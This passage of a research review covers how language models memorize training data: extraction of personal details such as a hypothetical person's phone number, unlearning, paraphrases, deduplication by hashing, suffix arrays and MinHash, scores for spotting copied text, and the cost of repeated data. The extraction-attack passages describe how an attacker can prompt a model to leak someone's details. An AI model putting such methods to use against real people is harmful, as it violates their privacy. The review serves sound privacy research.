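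Attacks succeeded considerably less often when the attacker had only the name. The model could produce the identification code after the rest of the biography, but when the prompt gave only the name, it continued with a generic statement. A failed attempt is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the information. Email addresses could be recovered with every type of prompt, but the model picked the right occupation less than half the time when the prompt gave only a name and nationality, even at high exposure counts. A model may store one fact from a document and not another, or store both and output only one.

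A model might therefore complete the sentence containing Mara Quill's phone number but fail to answer "How do I ring Mara Quill?" Weaker recall when the prompt gives only a name offers her little protection, since someone looking for her number may already know her employer and home town and could include them in the prompt.

Some apparent leaks are only guesses. Even the standard models, which had trained on none of the biographies, could often guess a nationality from a name. Researchers can use the zero-copy biographies to subtract such guesses from the results.

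Indirect inference was harder. Wei and colleagues inserted chat logs in which invented users' messages fit a short personal profile, such as a dancer who hates country music, but left out the profile itself. Given a username, the models did little better than chance at choosing the right profile from ten. Given a profile and ten usernames, the best model chose correctly 34 per cent of the time for chats with 64 copies. Stronger memorization of the chats lowered the probability that the models assigned to the profile, so memorizing what someone wrote did not automatically lead the models to infer that person's traits.

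Removing memorized text after training also proved difficult. Wei and colleagues tried three unlearning methods, which train a finished model further to make it lose chosen material. They targeted half of the book passages and biographies that had been inserted 256 times. Every method also damaged the model's memory of the other half, which it was supposed to keep.

### Paraphrases and test questions

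To compare exact copies with paraphrases, Wei and colleagues had another language model paraphrase each biography as many times as it would otherwise have been copied. They kept only the paraphrases that contained every personal detail. Given the rest of the biography, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on exact copies always chose the missing detail correctly, while the one trained on paraphrases did so 89 per cent of the time. But when the attacker had only a name, paraphrases did better at high counts. This suggests that exact copies tie a detail to the words around it, while varied wording ties it more closely to the person.

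The benefit of paraphrasing depended on model size. The researchers could not extract personal details from the 1-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases when they had it write the answer. They also paraphrased questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and both models then answered the original questions no better than chance. We may learn little about paraphrases in general from that failure, because even the standard 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens could barely do this kind of task. It got only 28 per cent of MMLU questions right, where guessing gives 25.

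Inserting test questions into the training data shows whether memorizing examples of a task helps with new ones. For models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy was enough to raise accuracy on the inserted questions from three of the tests, which covered factual recall and common sense. On questions that were not inserted, these models mostly did no better than the standard models, apart from small gains in factual recall and in some versions of one common-sense test.

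On WinoGrande, a test of what a pronoun refers to, training on some questions made models worse at others. Its questions come in pairs that differ by a word or two and have opposite answers. In "The jug didn't fit in the cupboard because it was too tall," "it" refers to the jug, but if "tall" is changed to "small," "it" refers to the cupboard. Wei and colleagues inserted only one question from each pair into the training data. The models did worse on the other question than on pairs they had never seen, probably because the familiar wording led them to repeat the memorized answer. Accuracy also fell as the number of copies rose when the training data contained a question in multiple-choice form and the test presented it as a sentence to complete.

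WinoGrande is designed to violate an assumption of Feldman's theory, that similar cases have the same answer. The lack of gains elsewhere is more relevant to ordinary learning, and Wei and colleagues suspect that a few test questions in a huge corpus are not enough to teach a task. The WinoGrande result suggests that the rule about passwords could fail when a new case resembles a stored story but calls for a different response.

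### Whether one exposure is enough

If models could memorize arbitrary text after a single exposure, removing duplicates would protect nobody whose details appeared once. Huang and colleagues argue that apparent cases are mostly an illusion. They checked 5,000 sequences from Pythia's training data and found that 94 per cent of those that the 6.9-billion-parameter model had memorized occurred at least once in every 5 million training examples. They then read the remaining, rarer ones and found four kinds:

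| Kind of sequence | Share of the rare cases |
|---|---|
| Text that follows a template, with the variable parts usually in the prompt | 54% |
| A variant of other texts, with different spacing, punctuation or wording | 21% |
| A pattern that continues itself, such as a number sequence | 17% |
| A combination of common patterns that the prompt determines | 8% |

In these cases, either the search had undercounted the copies or a version of the model saved before the sequence appeared could already produce it.

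Counting how often a passage appears can't rule out memorization from a single exposure, so Huang and colleagues also tested for it directly. They took Pythia models saved after 80,000 steps, inserted a new passage into one batch and trained for another 200 steps. Recall peaked 25 to 100 steps after the exposure. The 6.9-billion-parameter model did best with a batch of 128 examples, reproducing about 12 tokens of an ordinary passage and 5 of a shuffled one. Larger batches reduced recall because each example contributes less to an update, and Pythia's original training used batches of 1,024. The researchers conclude that a model of this size or smaller is extremely unlikely to memorize an arbitrary passage from one exposure.

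Duan, Khona and colleagues reach a different conclusion in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models* (2025). They followed sequences that had apparently occurred once in the training of a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and of Amber, an open 7-billion-parameter model. To exclude counting sequences and other simple patterns, they kept only texts that a standard compression program shortened by less than 20 per cent. They gave each model 32 tokens of a text and counted how many single-token edits would turn its continuation into the true next 64 tokens.

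Most of these sequences were never memorized. For the few that were, recall fluctuated between saved versions of the model rather than fading steadily. Some sequences that needed more than 50 edits at step 10,000 needed fewer than 10 at some point in the next 10,000 steps, with no identified second exposure. Duan and colleagues call these latent memories. They could recover the sequences early by adding small random changes to the model's parameters 200 times and keeping the best result. The same procedure failed for sequences that the model had not memorized and for those it had not yet been trained on. Sampling 200 continuations from the unchanged model also failed to recover the latent memories.

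The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Huang and colleagues report an average for 16 passages they chose in advance, whereas Duan and colleagues searched a huge number of sequences for exceptions. A model could average 12 tokens and still retain a few texts much better. Exact matching also gives lower figures than a measure that tolerates a few wrong tokens.

The printed examples suggest another explanation, that many of the exceptions were not really single exposures. One is an automatic reply telling Spanish speakers in a technical chat room where to find help, and another is a blog's disclaimer about product claims. The study's earlier version, *Uncovering Latent Memories* (2024), includes a Creative Commons licence notice from a journal article. Texts like these appear all over the web with small changes. Duan and colleagues counted a sequence as repeated only if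 another training example shared at least 30 consecutive tokens with it, so they would miss a version whose changes left no shared run that long. The compression filter doesn't remove stock phrases, because it detects repetition within a text, not across the web.

Such variants could also explain why a memory returns. A model that trains on another version of the disclaimer at step 15,000 would get better at reproducing the original without seeing it again. In the chat-room example, the model's later continuations move towards a differently worded reply, which suggests that it had learned from other versions. A few printed examples can't show that variants explain every case. One could separate the two explanations by comparing a model that trained on a sequence once with an otherwise identical model that never did, as Huang and colleagues do for inserted passages.

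The experiments with assigned counts mostly support Huang and colleagues. One copy had at most a faint effect on the Hubble models' loss, and Xu and colleagues found no 50-token recitation of passages with fewer than eight copies. But none of these models had more than 8 billion parameters, and larger models memorize from fewer copies. Phone numbers are also much shorter than the passages in these tests. Quill's seven digits are only a few tokens, so a model might retain them briefly after one exposure, and whether it kept them would depend on later training.

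### How the training objective changes the effect of a copy

Models that see the same texts the same number of times can memorize different amounts if their training objectives differ. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* compares two 3-billion-parameter models, each trained on about 103 billion tokens. One trained in the usual way, predicting each token from those before it. The other also learned to fill gaps, as coding assistants do when they insert code into an existing file. For this, the researchers cut documents at two random points and moved the middle to the end, so the model saw the text on both sides before predicting the middle.

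Both models trained on the same book excerpts, repeated between 1 and 128 times. Before assigning the counts, the researchers balanced the groups by how predictable the excerpts were to a model that had not trained on them. They tested about 337,000 spans by giving the models 100 tokens and calculating the probability each assigned to the next 32. The ordinary model gave the true continuation a probability of at least 0.1 per cent for 3,279 spans, and the gap-filling model did so for 2,230.

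The ordinary model showed the same diminishing returns from additional copies as GPT-Neo. The gap-filling model started more slowly, but its extraction rate rose roughly linearly with the number of copies, and at 128 copies it passed the ordinary model on these 32-token spans. For longer spans, it needed more copies to catch up. On a measure that gives credit for partial matches, it was slightly ahead overall. The two models did about equally well on general tests, so a difference in overall ability probably doesn't explain the result.

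The researchers propose that the ordinary model trains on the same text in the same order at every repeat, which strengthens one long continuation, while the gap-filling model trains on copies that are each cut differently, which spreads its learning over many partial reconstructions. This resembles the difference between exact copies and paraphrases, although here the words stay the same. The experiment changes the objective and the variety of the copies together, so it can't show which matters more. The text before a gap still mattered much more than the text after it. Recall fell much further when the researchers replaced the true opening with unrelated text than when they replaced the ending.

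The loss function can change recall even when the number of exposures stays the same. In *Memory Dial*, Zhang and Emami (2026) added a second term to the usual loss that penalizes a model more heavily when it does not clearly prefer the correct next token. They inserted 50 questions from each of five tests into the training data and varied only the weight of the new term. Across six models, raising the weight from zero to its maximum increased accuracy on the inserted questions by about 3 to 38 percentage points, while accuracy on 950 other questions from each test stayed about the same. The extra term also lowered the loss on texts that occurred only once, but rare sequences remained harder to recall than frequent ones.

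## Removing duplicates and what it does for privacy

If a model memorizes a text mainly because it trained on many copies, a developer can reduce memorization by deleting the extra copies before training. How well this works depends on what the software recognizes as a copy. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found one garbled 61-word sentence about wedding design 61,036 times in C4, a collection of 360 million web documents, even though C4's developers had already removed repeated paragraphs.

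### How software finds duplicates

The simplest method for removing duplicates computes a hash of each document, a short code that changes if the text changes at all, and keeps one document per hash. It misses copies that differ by a single comma and passages shared by otherwise different documents.

Exact substring matching finds passages that documents share. The program joins all the documents into one long string and builds a suffix array, which lists every position in the string, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows. If two pages contain the sentence "Mara Quill's phone number is 555-0142", the two positions where it begins end up next to each other in the list, because the text after them starts the same way. The program therefore only has to compare neighbours, not every pair of documents. When two documents shared a run of at least 50 tokens, Lee and colleagues deleted that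 run from one of them.

Changing one word in every 40 defeats this method, because no shared run reaches 50 tokens. Quill's sentence, at about 20 tokens, is also too short for the software to detect. If a thousand different pages contained it, the software would keep every copy unless the surrounding text also matched.

Near-duplicate matching compares whole documents by the short word sequences they contain. For example, one document might read "The assistant found a password and reported it" and another "The assistant found a login and reported it". Each contains seven pairs of neighbouring words. They share five pairs and have nine different pairs between them, so their overlap, called the Jaccard index, is 5/9, or about 0.56. Lee and colleagues used runs of five tokens instead of pairs of words. By that measure, two 500-token documents that differ in one token have an overlap of about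 0.98.

Computing the overlap for every pair of documents would take far too long, so MinHash estimates it. The method gives each word pair a fixed random number and records the smallest number in each document. In the example, each of the nine word pairs is equally likely to have the smallest number, and the two documents have the same smallest number exactly when that pair is one of the five they share. The chance of a match is 5/9, the same as the overlap, so the share of matches across many different numberings gives a good estimate.

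Lee and colleagues' settings correspond to 9,000 numbers per document in 450 groups of 20. Two documents become candidates if all 20 numbers match in at least one group. For documents with overlap s, the probability of this is

1 − (1 − s²⁰)⁴⁵⁰

which is 0.04 per cent for an overlap of 0.5, 30 per cent for 0.7 and 99.5 per cent for 0.8. The software then counts the edits needed to turn one candidate into the other, and treats the two as duplicates only if they are more than 80 per cent similar. Because it compares whole documents, it misses a paragraph that appears in two long pages with little else in common.

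Software can also match documents by meaning. *Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024) describes a method in which a pretrained model converts each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. The developer then removes documents whose embeddings are closer than a chosen threshold. This can catch paraphrases that share few words. It would probably miss a phone number that appears in both a CV and a club newsletter, since the documents cover different topics. It might also delete several different stories about reporting a stray password because they resemble one another.

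### Retraining without the duplicates

To measure the effect on memorization, Lee and colleagues trained three 1.5-billion-parameter models, each for about two passes over its data. The first used the original C4, the second used C4 without near-duplicate documents (3 per cent of the total), and the third used C4 without repeated 50-token runs (7 per cent of the tokens). The researchers then generated 100,000 samples from each model without a prompt and counted the tokens in runs of at least 50 tokens copied from the training data.

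| Training data | Copied tokens after one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.93% | 1.57% |
| Near-duplicate documents removed | 0.19% | 0.26% |
| Repeated runs removed | 0.14% | 0.17% |

Removing a small part of the data reduced copying by a factor of 6 to 14. The researchers trained only one large model on each version of the data, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance. Some repetition got past the filters. When prompted with the first 32 tokens of documents that had duplicates in the original data, even the models trained on deduplicated data copied the continuation more often than they did for unique documents.

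Lee and colleagues counted all copied text the same way, whether it was a phone number, an advertisement or a famous quotation. They noticed that much of the memorized text was fairly harmless, so the drop in copying doesn't show an equal drop in leaked secrets. They also warn that deleting repeated text can remove an attribution while leaving the material it refers to.

In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) examined how the number of duplicates affects copying. They generated large amounts of text from models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters and counted how often each 100-character training sequence appeared. On average, a sequence with 10 copies in the training data appeared about 1,000 times as often as a sequence with one. If models reproduced sequences in proportion to their number of copies, it would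 have appeared only 10 times as often.

This steep rise can be consistent with the diminishing returns that Carlini and colleagues found in GPT-Neo. Their test measured only whether a model could finish a passage, and once it can, further copies don't change the result. Kandpal and colleagues gave the model no opening text, so it had to produce the whole sequence itself, and extra copies can keep making that more likely. As with other naturally occurring counts, part of the rise may reflect the kind of text people copy rather than the number of copies.

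Kandpal and colleagues tested deduplication directly on two models that Lee and colleagues had trained, one on the original C4 and one on C4 with repeated stretches of text removed. Their result is therefore a second measurement of the same models, not an independent replication. In a million samples, the first model produced 1,427,212 different 400-character sequences from its training data, and the second produced 68,090, about 21 times fewer. The share of all such sequences in the training data that the model produced fell from about 1 in 700 to 1 in 14,000.

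The researchers chose 400 characters so that the sequences would exceed the 50-token minimum for removal. The result therefore applies to passages whose copies the filter could delete, and is not direct evidence about something as short as a seven-digit phone number.

### Telling copied text from new text

An attacker who generates text from a model also has to work out which parts come from the training data. Kandpal and colleagues tested three scores for doing this. Each compares the model's predictions for a text against a separate measure of how easy the text is to predict. The three measures are a second model's predictions, the text's size after compression, and the original model's predictions for the same text in lower case.

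Kandpal and colleagues rated each score by the chance that it ranks a copied sequence above a new one, where 0.5 is guessing. Deduplication lowered this chance from 0.76 to 0.67 for the compression score and from 0.86 to 0.68 for the lower-case score, but only from 0.88 to 0.87 for the score that uses a second model. A model trained on deduplicated data produces far fewer training passages, but an attacker using the second-model score can recognize them almost as easily. Kandpal and colleagues suggest that these remaining passages may be unusual and so easier to detect.

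In another test, on a model with 345 million parameters, all three scores did little better than guessing for sequences that occurred once in the training data. But a few of these sequences were more exposed than the average suggests. When the researchers set the best score to flag only one in 1,000 new sequences by mistake, it still flagged 10 per cent of the sequences that occurred once and as many as 60 per cent of heavily repeated ones. Some of the sequences that seemed to occur once may have had uncounted near-duplicates.

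### Near-duplicates that add up

Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, measured how much near-duplicates contribute to memorization. They generated 100-token passages and put ten versions of each, one original and nine altered, into a public-domain book. After training existing models further on 100 such books, they tested how well they could tell the original passages from similar ones that the models had never trained on. They then worked out how many exact copies would have made the originals equally easy to detect.

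The table shows results for GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion parameters. A value of 1 means an altered version contributes as much as an exact copy, and 0 means it contributes nothing.

| Change to the 100-token passage | Value of each altered version |
|---|---|
| 1 token replaced | 0.91 |
| 5 tokens replaced | 0.78 |
| 10 tokens replaced | 0.65 |
| 50 tokens replaced | 0.19 |
| 1 random token inserted between every 20 | 0.83 |
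| Paraphrase by GPT-4o | 0.34 |
| Paraphrase by Llama 3 8B | 0.13 |

The original plus nine variants with ten tokens replaced in each had about the same effect as seven exact copies. Three other models, from Google, Microsoft and Meta, gave similar results. The often-quoted figure of 0.8 applies only to light edits that change about five tokens in a hundred.

The effect depends mostly on shared words rather than shared meaning. The paraphrases with the most wording in common with the original contributed the most. Replacing ten tokens with plausible alternatives gave a value of 0.65, only slightly above the 0.54 for random replacements. But this test measures memory of a particular passage, and a paraphrase that barely improves recall of the wording may still teach the fact, as the paraphrased biographies did in the larger Hubble models.

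Near-duplicates also made passages easier to extract. Shilov and colleagues gave GPT-Neo 2.7B the first 50 tokens of a passage and scored its continuation from 0 to 1 for similarity to the real one. The average score was 0.34 when the model had trained on ten exact copies, 0.20 when nine of the ten had ten tokens replaced, and 0.11 when it had trained on a single copy. These were small models, and all ten versions of a passage were in one book within a training set of 8.8 million tokens, so they made up a far larger share of the training data than ten copies would in pretraining.

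To see how many near-duplicates get past ordinary filters, the researchers searched SlimPajama, a corpus of 627 billion tokens. Its developers had halved its size by removing documents with an overlap above 0.8. The researchers started with 100 passages that each still occurred about 1,000 times. Each had, on average, roughly 4,000 further near-duplicates within 14 edits, estimated from a scan of 5 per cent of the corpus. Removing shared runs of 50 tokens would still leave about 2,500 near-duplicates within 20 edits and 6,000 within 30.

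Because the researchers chose heavily repeated passages, these numbers don't show how many near-duplicates a private email has. One example is a series of Wikipedia articles about French communes, which follow the same template but differ in names and details. Training on such pages reinforces the words they share. A directory that lists thousands of people in the same wording would help a model memorize the wording but not Quill's number. Twenty slightly different reposts of a message containing her number would help it memorize the number.

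People can also deliberately use near-duplicates to get past a filter. Shilov and colleagues (2024) proposed them as "copyright traps", passages that an author hides in published work to check later whether a model trained on it. Replacing as few as four to eight tokens in each 100-token copy can leave no shared run of 50 tokens. With four tokens replaced, a test for telling the planted passages from unseen ones still scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for ten exact copies and 0.59 for one.

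Stricter removal doesn't eliminate the effect. Liu and colleagues deleted every family of news articles containing a near-duplicate with an overlap of 0.8 or more, then fine-tuned Pythia again. They used a test for whether an exact record was in the training data, set to give false alarms 5 per cent of the time. For records whose most similar versions had been deleted, the test still gave false alarms in 66 to 71 per cent of cases, because the model had trained on less similar versions. For this reason, Cooper and colleagues count a text as part of the training data if the data contain a near-duplicate of it.

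### Who becomes safer

Maricato (2026), in *Leak It*, tested deduplication on real personal details in 500 documents from the Pile, 300 with an email address and 200 with a telephone number. Maricato gave a Pythia model the text just before the address or number and sampled 32 continuations. A document counted as leaked if the model produced the exact detail after this text but not after an unrelated opening.

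By this measure, Pythia with 2.8 billion parameters leaked 12.8 per cent of the details, and the version trained on the deduplicated Pile leaked 14.0 per cent. Before the check with unrelated openings, both models produced 77 of the details, only the ordinary model produced another 9, and only the deduplicated model produced another 13. The difference between 9 and 13 is well within chance, but the test was too small to detect a reduction of a few percentage points. The attack also requires the text leading up to the detail, so it may succeed where unprompted generation would not.

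The way the two Pythia models were trained may explain part of the result. Removing near-duplicate documents reduced the Pile from about 300 billion tokens to 207 billion, but both models trained on about 300 billion, so the deduplicated version made about one and a half passes over its data. A document with a hundred near-duplicates lost most of its exposures, while a document with no near-duplicates went from about one exposure to one and a half. When a developer keeps the length of training fixed, deduplication moves exposures from copied texts to unique ones.

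Deduplication reduces the number of texts at high risk, which mainly protects people whose details appear in long passages that others have copied. It doesn't directly help someone whose phone number appears on only one page, because there is no second copy to delete. If the number appears in fifty different documents, deduplication may leave all fifty in the training data. It sets no upper limit on what a model may reveal about either person, whereas differential privacy limits the influence of each protected training sequence.

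### What developers do now

Deduplication is now a routine part of data preparation, as are several other steps that affect exposure counts. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. The company removed exact copies by hashing, used MinHash to find likely near-duplicates, and then compared most of those candidates by edit distance. It did this within each source and across the whole mixture, and accepted some wrong deletions to find more duplicates quickly.

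Reflection AI's parsing and exact deduplication reduced 245 billion raw web pages to 97 billion documents. Near-duplicate removal then cut the English and technical web text from 111 trillion tokens to 53 trillion. These steps compare whole documents, so two different pages with the same phone number would both be kept. Reflection AI also filtered personal information out of the pretraining data, which can protect people whose details appear only once if the filter recognizes those details. Lee and colleagues wrote that deduplication is not enough for data such as bank passwords and medical records, which they said should never be in training data.

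After removing duplicates, Reflection AI deliberately repeated the data it considered most valuable. The final mixture had 13.7 trillion unique tokens, each used 1.73 times on average. The average was 1.51 for English web text, 2.11 for science and mathematics, and 2.32 for code. For English web pages, the company adapted a method from Olmo 3 that repeats higher-quality pages more often, up to about twice. A surviving document's exposure count therefore depends on its subject, its quality score, and how many copies the filters missed.

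This upsampling works against part of the privacy gain. In one of Kandpal and colleagues' small models, doubling the number of passes over the training data roughly tripled how often the model generated training sequences, whether they had many copies or only one. Code was repeated most, on average, in Beam's pretraining. In Maricato's test of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, personal details leaked from 36 per cent of code and configuration files, compared with 12 per cent of prose documents. Those rates can't be applied to Beam, which had a filter for personal information and trained on about 80 times as many tokens, so each document made up a much smaller share of its training.

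## What repeated data costs in general ability

Repeating a text in training leaves less room for new text, and may change what a model learns from the rest of its data. The second effect matters because filters miss many duplicates and developers such as Reflection AI deliberately repeat the text they value most. Researchers usually measure this effect by the loss on held-out text, which is ordinary text that they kept out of training.

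### The peak at intermediate repeat counts

In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained models of many sizes on 100 billion tokens each. In their main experiment, 90 per cent of the tokens came from text that appeared once and 10 per cent from a small pool of repeated text. They kept these shares fixed and varied the size of the pool, so text in a pool one-tenth the size appeared ten times as often.

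The loss on held-out text was highest at an intermediate number of repeats. For a model with 800 million parameters, this was about 100 repeats of a pool equal to 0.1 per cent of the training data, so repeated text made up a tenth of the total. The model then did little better than one with 340 million parameters trained without repetition. Leaving out the repeated text would have done much less harm. The damage peaked at about the point where the loss on the repeated text approached zero, which suggests a link to memorization.

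Repetition particularly harmed the models' ability to copy text from earlier in a prompt. If "Mara Quill" appears early in a prompt and "Mara" appears again later, a model can predict "Quill" even if it has never trained on the name. Parts of the network called induction heads do this by finding the earlier occurrence of a token and predicting whatever followed it. Hernandez and colleagues tested copying by measuring the loss on a paragraph of *Harry Potter* repeated 11 times. When only 3 per cent of the training tokens were repeats, the most harmful repeat counts made some models copy only as well as a model a third of their size. General loss rose only as much as it would from making the model about 15 per cent smaller.

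A measure of how well the induction heads find the right earlier token also fell more than general ability did. The two kinds of damage occurred together, but the researchers could not establish how one led to the other. Tracing the contributions of individual heads in a two-layer model did not show whether the induction heads had weakened or other heads were interfering with them.

The harm can persist after the model forgets the repeated text. In an extreme case, where 90 per cent of the tokens were repeats, the researchers fine-tuned the model on Python code. It soon forgot the repeated text but still did worse than a model trained on Python from scratch.

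### The cost measured in compute

Hernandez and colleagues trained every model on the same number of tokens, which by later standards was too many for the small models and too few for the large ones. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, increased the amount of data with model size. They trained models of six sizes, from 34 million to 344 million parameters, on deduplicated educational web text. Their standard runs used 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. As in the earlier study, 10 per cent of the tokens were repeats, but this time they were exact copies of whole documents, shuffled in among the rest.

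The table shows the worst case for the smallest and largest models.

| | 34M parameters | 344M parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 680 million | 6.9 billion |
| Most harmful exposure count | about 1,400 | about 155 |
| Size of the repeated pool at that count | about 50,000 tokens | about 4.5 million tokens |
| Compute-equivalent loss | 0.19 | 0.33 |

Across all the settings they tried, the highest loss was between 1.0 and 4.2 per cent above that of a model trained without repeats. This sounds minor, but loss falls so slowly with extra computing power that a small increase can cancel a large part of a training run. Compute-equivalent loss expresses the damage as the share of the run's compute that was in effect wasted. To calculate it, Chudnovsky and colleagues fitted a curve to the six models trained without repeats:

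L(C) = 2.365 + 6.647 × 10⁵ × C^(−0.317)

L is the loss on held-out text and C is the number of arithmetic operations in training, which is about 120 times the square of the number of parameters in the standard runs. If a run with repeats used C operations, and the curve reaches the same loss at C* operations, then

compute-equivalent loss = 1 − C*/C

For the largest model, C is about 1.42 × 10¹⁹, and the curve gives a loss of 2.93 without repeats. Suppose a run with repeats ends at 3.005, which is 2.6 per cent higher. That is 0.64 above the curve's floor of 2.365, so

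C* = (6.647 × 10⁵ / 0.64)^(1/0.317) ≈ 9.5 × 10¹⁸

C*/C is then 0.67 and the compute-equivalent loss is 0.33, the figure in the table. The model is only as good as one trained with two-thirds of the compute and no repeats. The repeats used only a tenth of the compute, so they must also have harmed what the model learned from the other nine-tenths.

The exact percentages are uncertain, because the researchers ran each setting once and fitted a three-parameter curve to six points. They consider the peak at intermediate counts more reliable. They kept weight decay at 0.01 and did not tune the learning rate separately for each size. In other experiments, stronger weight decay reduced the harm from repetition, so better tuning might have reduced it here too.

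The loss in general ability also depends on what share of the data is repeated. Texts repeated up to 256 times did not affect the Hubble models' general ability, but they made up at most 0.08 per cent of the tokens. Chudnovsky and colleagues tested only one share of repeated data, 10 per cent.

They summarized how the most harmful exposure count changes with the number of parameters, N, as

R = 2.31 × 10¹⁰ × N^(−0.96)

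A model ten times as large therefore reaches its worst point at about a ninth of the exposure count. The formula gives about 7 exposures for a model with 8 billion parameters and one for a model with about 62 billion, which would mean that the text does the most harm to the larger model when it isn't repeated. Chudnovsky and colleagues warn against treating the formula as exact for very large models, but they take it as a sign that the capacity to memorize grows faster than compute. In their fit, however, the most harmful pool grows slightly more slowly than compute, though much faster than the number of training tokens.

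### Why both extremes do less harm

Hernandez and colleagues suggest that a model gives up some general ability to memorize the repeated text because doing so lowers its average training loss. A model with 800 million parameters has a loss of about 2.0 per token on ordinary text, and one with 400 million has a loss of about 2.2. Fully memorized text has a loss of zero. If the larger model memorized the repeated tenth and became as weak as the smaller one on everything else, its average loss would be

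0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98

This is slightly below 2.0, so training would favour the exchange even though it makes the model much worse on new text.

A model can't always memorize repeated text, and doing so doesn't always take much capacity away from its general abilities. If the pool of repeated text is large and each text appears only a few times, the model has neither the capacity nor enough exposures to memorize it. If the pool is tiny and appears thousands of times, memorizing it takes little capacity. In between, the model can memorize the pool, but only by using much of its capacity. This is a hypothesis, since the researchers did not measure how much capacity the repeated text took up.

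Chudnovsky and colleagues reproduced the peak in linear regression, which has no induction heads or layers. Suppose a regression predicts house prices from listings, but prices also depend on the view, which the listings omit. Across 100 different houses, the effects of good and bad views partly cancel out. With 100 copies of one house with a sea view, nothing cancels out, and the regression wrongly attributes the high price to that house's floor area and number of rooms.

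The formula for the expected error on new examples shows the difference:

error = ‖β‖² × [1 + tr(B⁻¹(C₁ + r²C₂)B⁻¹)], where B = C₁ + rC₂

β holds the true weights of the missing features, r is the number of copies, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The matrix C₁ summarizes the visible features of the unrepeated examples, and C₂ does the same for the repeated ones. Each repeated example counts r times as evidence, which gives the r in B. But its copies all share one hidden error, so adding them multiplies that error's variance by r², rather than by r as it would if the errors were independent.

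If the total number of repeated examples is fixed, more copies of each house mean fewer different houses. Each added copy of a house distorts the fit more until the learner matches that house's price almost exactly. After that, more copies add little distortion, while the number of houses causing it keeps falling. The harm is therefore greatest at an intermediate number of copies. In simulations, the most harmful pool of repeated houses grew with the number of features the learner could see, much as the most harmful pool grew with model size in the language models.

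The result shows that duplication alone can produce a peak, but not that the same process causes the peak seen in language models. The regression has a single exact solution and does not model the gradual training of a neural network.

### Repeating the whole corpus

Repeating the whole dataset a few times does far less damage. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained more than 400 models to find out what developers should do when new text runs out. A model with 8.7 billion parameters, trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens, had a loss only 0.5 per cent higher than the same model trained for one pass over 178 billion unique tokens.

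They estimated how much new text the repeated text is worth:

D′ = U + 15U × (1 − e^(−R/15))

U is the number of different tokens and R is the number of passes after the first. By this formula, four passes over a corpus are worth as much as new text 3.7 times its size, 16 passes are worth about 10.5 times its size, and no number of passes is worth more than 16 times its size. Under the formula, extra passes never do harm, but in some experiments, such as those with 44 passes, the loss began to rise partway through training.

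Four passes are far below the exposure counts that did the most harm in Chudnovsky and colleagues' models. The number of tokens between exposures may also matter. At the most harmful count for their largest model, each repeated document reappeared about every 44 million tokens on average, whereas in the 8.7-billion-parameter run a document reappeared only after tens of billions of tokens.

*Train Smarter, Not Longer* (Zuo, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found that a 100-million-parameter model's advantage on text it had trained on mostly disappeared after another 1 to 5 billion tokens. The researchers then repeated 0.8 billion tokens of mathematics, mixed with different amounts of web text to space out the repeats. Accuracy on a mathematics test peaked after about 30 passes when each pass contained 0.85 billion tokens in total, after about 125 passes at 0.95 billion, and after about 175 at 1.6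 billion. More web text adds variety as well as spacing, so the experiment doesn't fully separate their effects. Adding 6 per cent web text helped much more than such a small change in spacing could explain.

*Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026) also suggests that four passes is not a fixed limit. Min trained models repeatedly on the same 1 billion tokens with different batch sizes. A model with 1.5 billion parameters did best after 8 passes with batches of 512 sequences, but with batches of 64 it did best after 20 passes and reached a lower loss. Small batches make updates noisier, which probably keeps the model from fitting the repeated text too closely.

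Min then regrouped the documents into new sequences on every pass and changed how the model stores its vocabulary. The best number of passes rose to 32 for this model and to 240 for one with 153 million parameters. At the same batch size, training repeatedly on 1 billion tokens was about as good as training once on 8 billion.

Min's illustrative estimate is that these gains would take 214 passes, or more than 22 years, for a model with 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion different tokens. The experiments used at most 3 billion different tokens. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) reports that the useful number of passes grows with the size of the dataset, which also contradicts the idea of a single limit for every corpus.

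Good text can be worth repeating even when repetition hurts performance. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) compared training on a large web collection with training on the tenth of its documents that a quality classifier rated highest. Ten passes over this subset gave better results on 22 tasks than one pass over the whole collection, provided that the researchers increased weight decay. New text of the same high quality still worked better than repeated text. A model with 12.6 billion parameters scored 0.550 after one pass over new text, compared with 0.489 after ten passes over a tenth as much text with ordinary weight decay, and 0.523 when weight decay was doubled.

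### When removing more duplicates does not help

Removing more duplicates does not always produce a better model. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) tested deduplication on 96 snapshots of the web, taken over about ten years, which contained roughly 36 trillion tokens after basic filtering. Removing near-duplicates across all the snapshots left 4 trillion tokens, but models trained on a sample of these did little better than models trained without deduplication. Removing duplicates only within each snapshot left 20 trillion tokens and produced clearly better models.

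To find out why, Penedo and colleagues examined a snapshot from 2013. They had removed duplicates by working backwards from the newest snapshot, so the 2013 snapshot had lost every page that also appeared in a later one. The remaining 10 per cent contained many advertisements, keyword lists and badly formatted pages. A model trained on it did worse than one trained on the 90 per cent they had removed. Good pages often stay online for years and appear in many snapshots, so keeping only one copy of each made poor pages a larger share of the dataset.

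This experiment is better evidence about the effect of which pages a model trains on than about the effect of repetition. Each test model trained on 350 billion tokens, less than 2 per cent of the 20-trillion-token version, so even a page found in all 96 snapshots would have appeared in training only once or twice on average.

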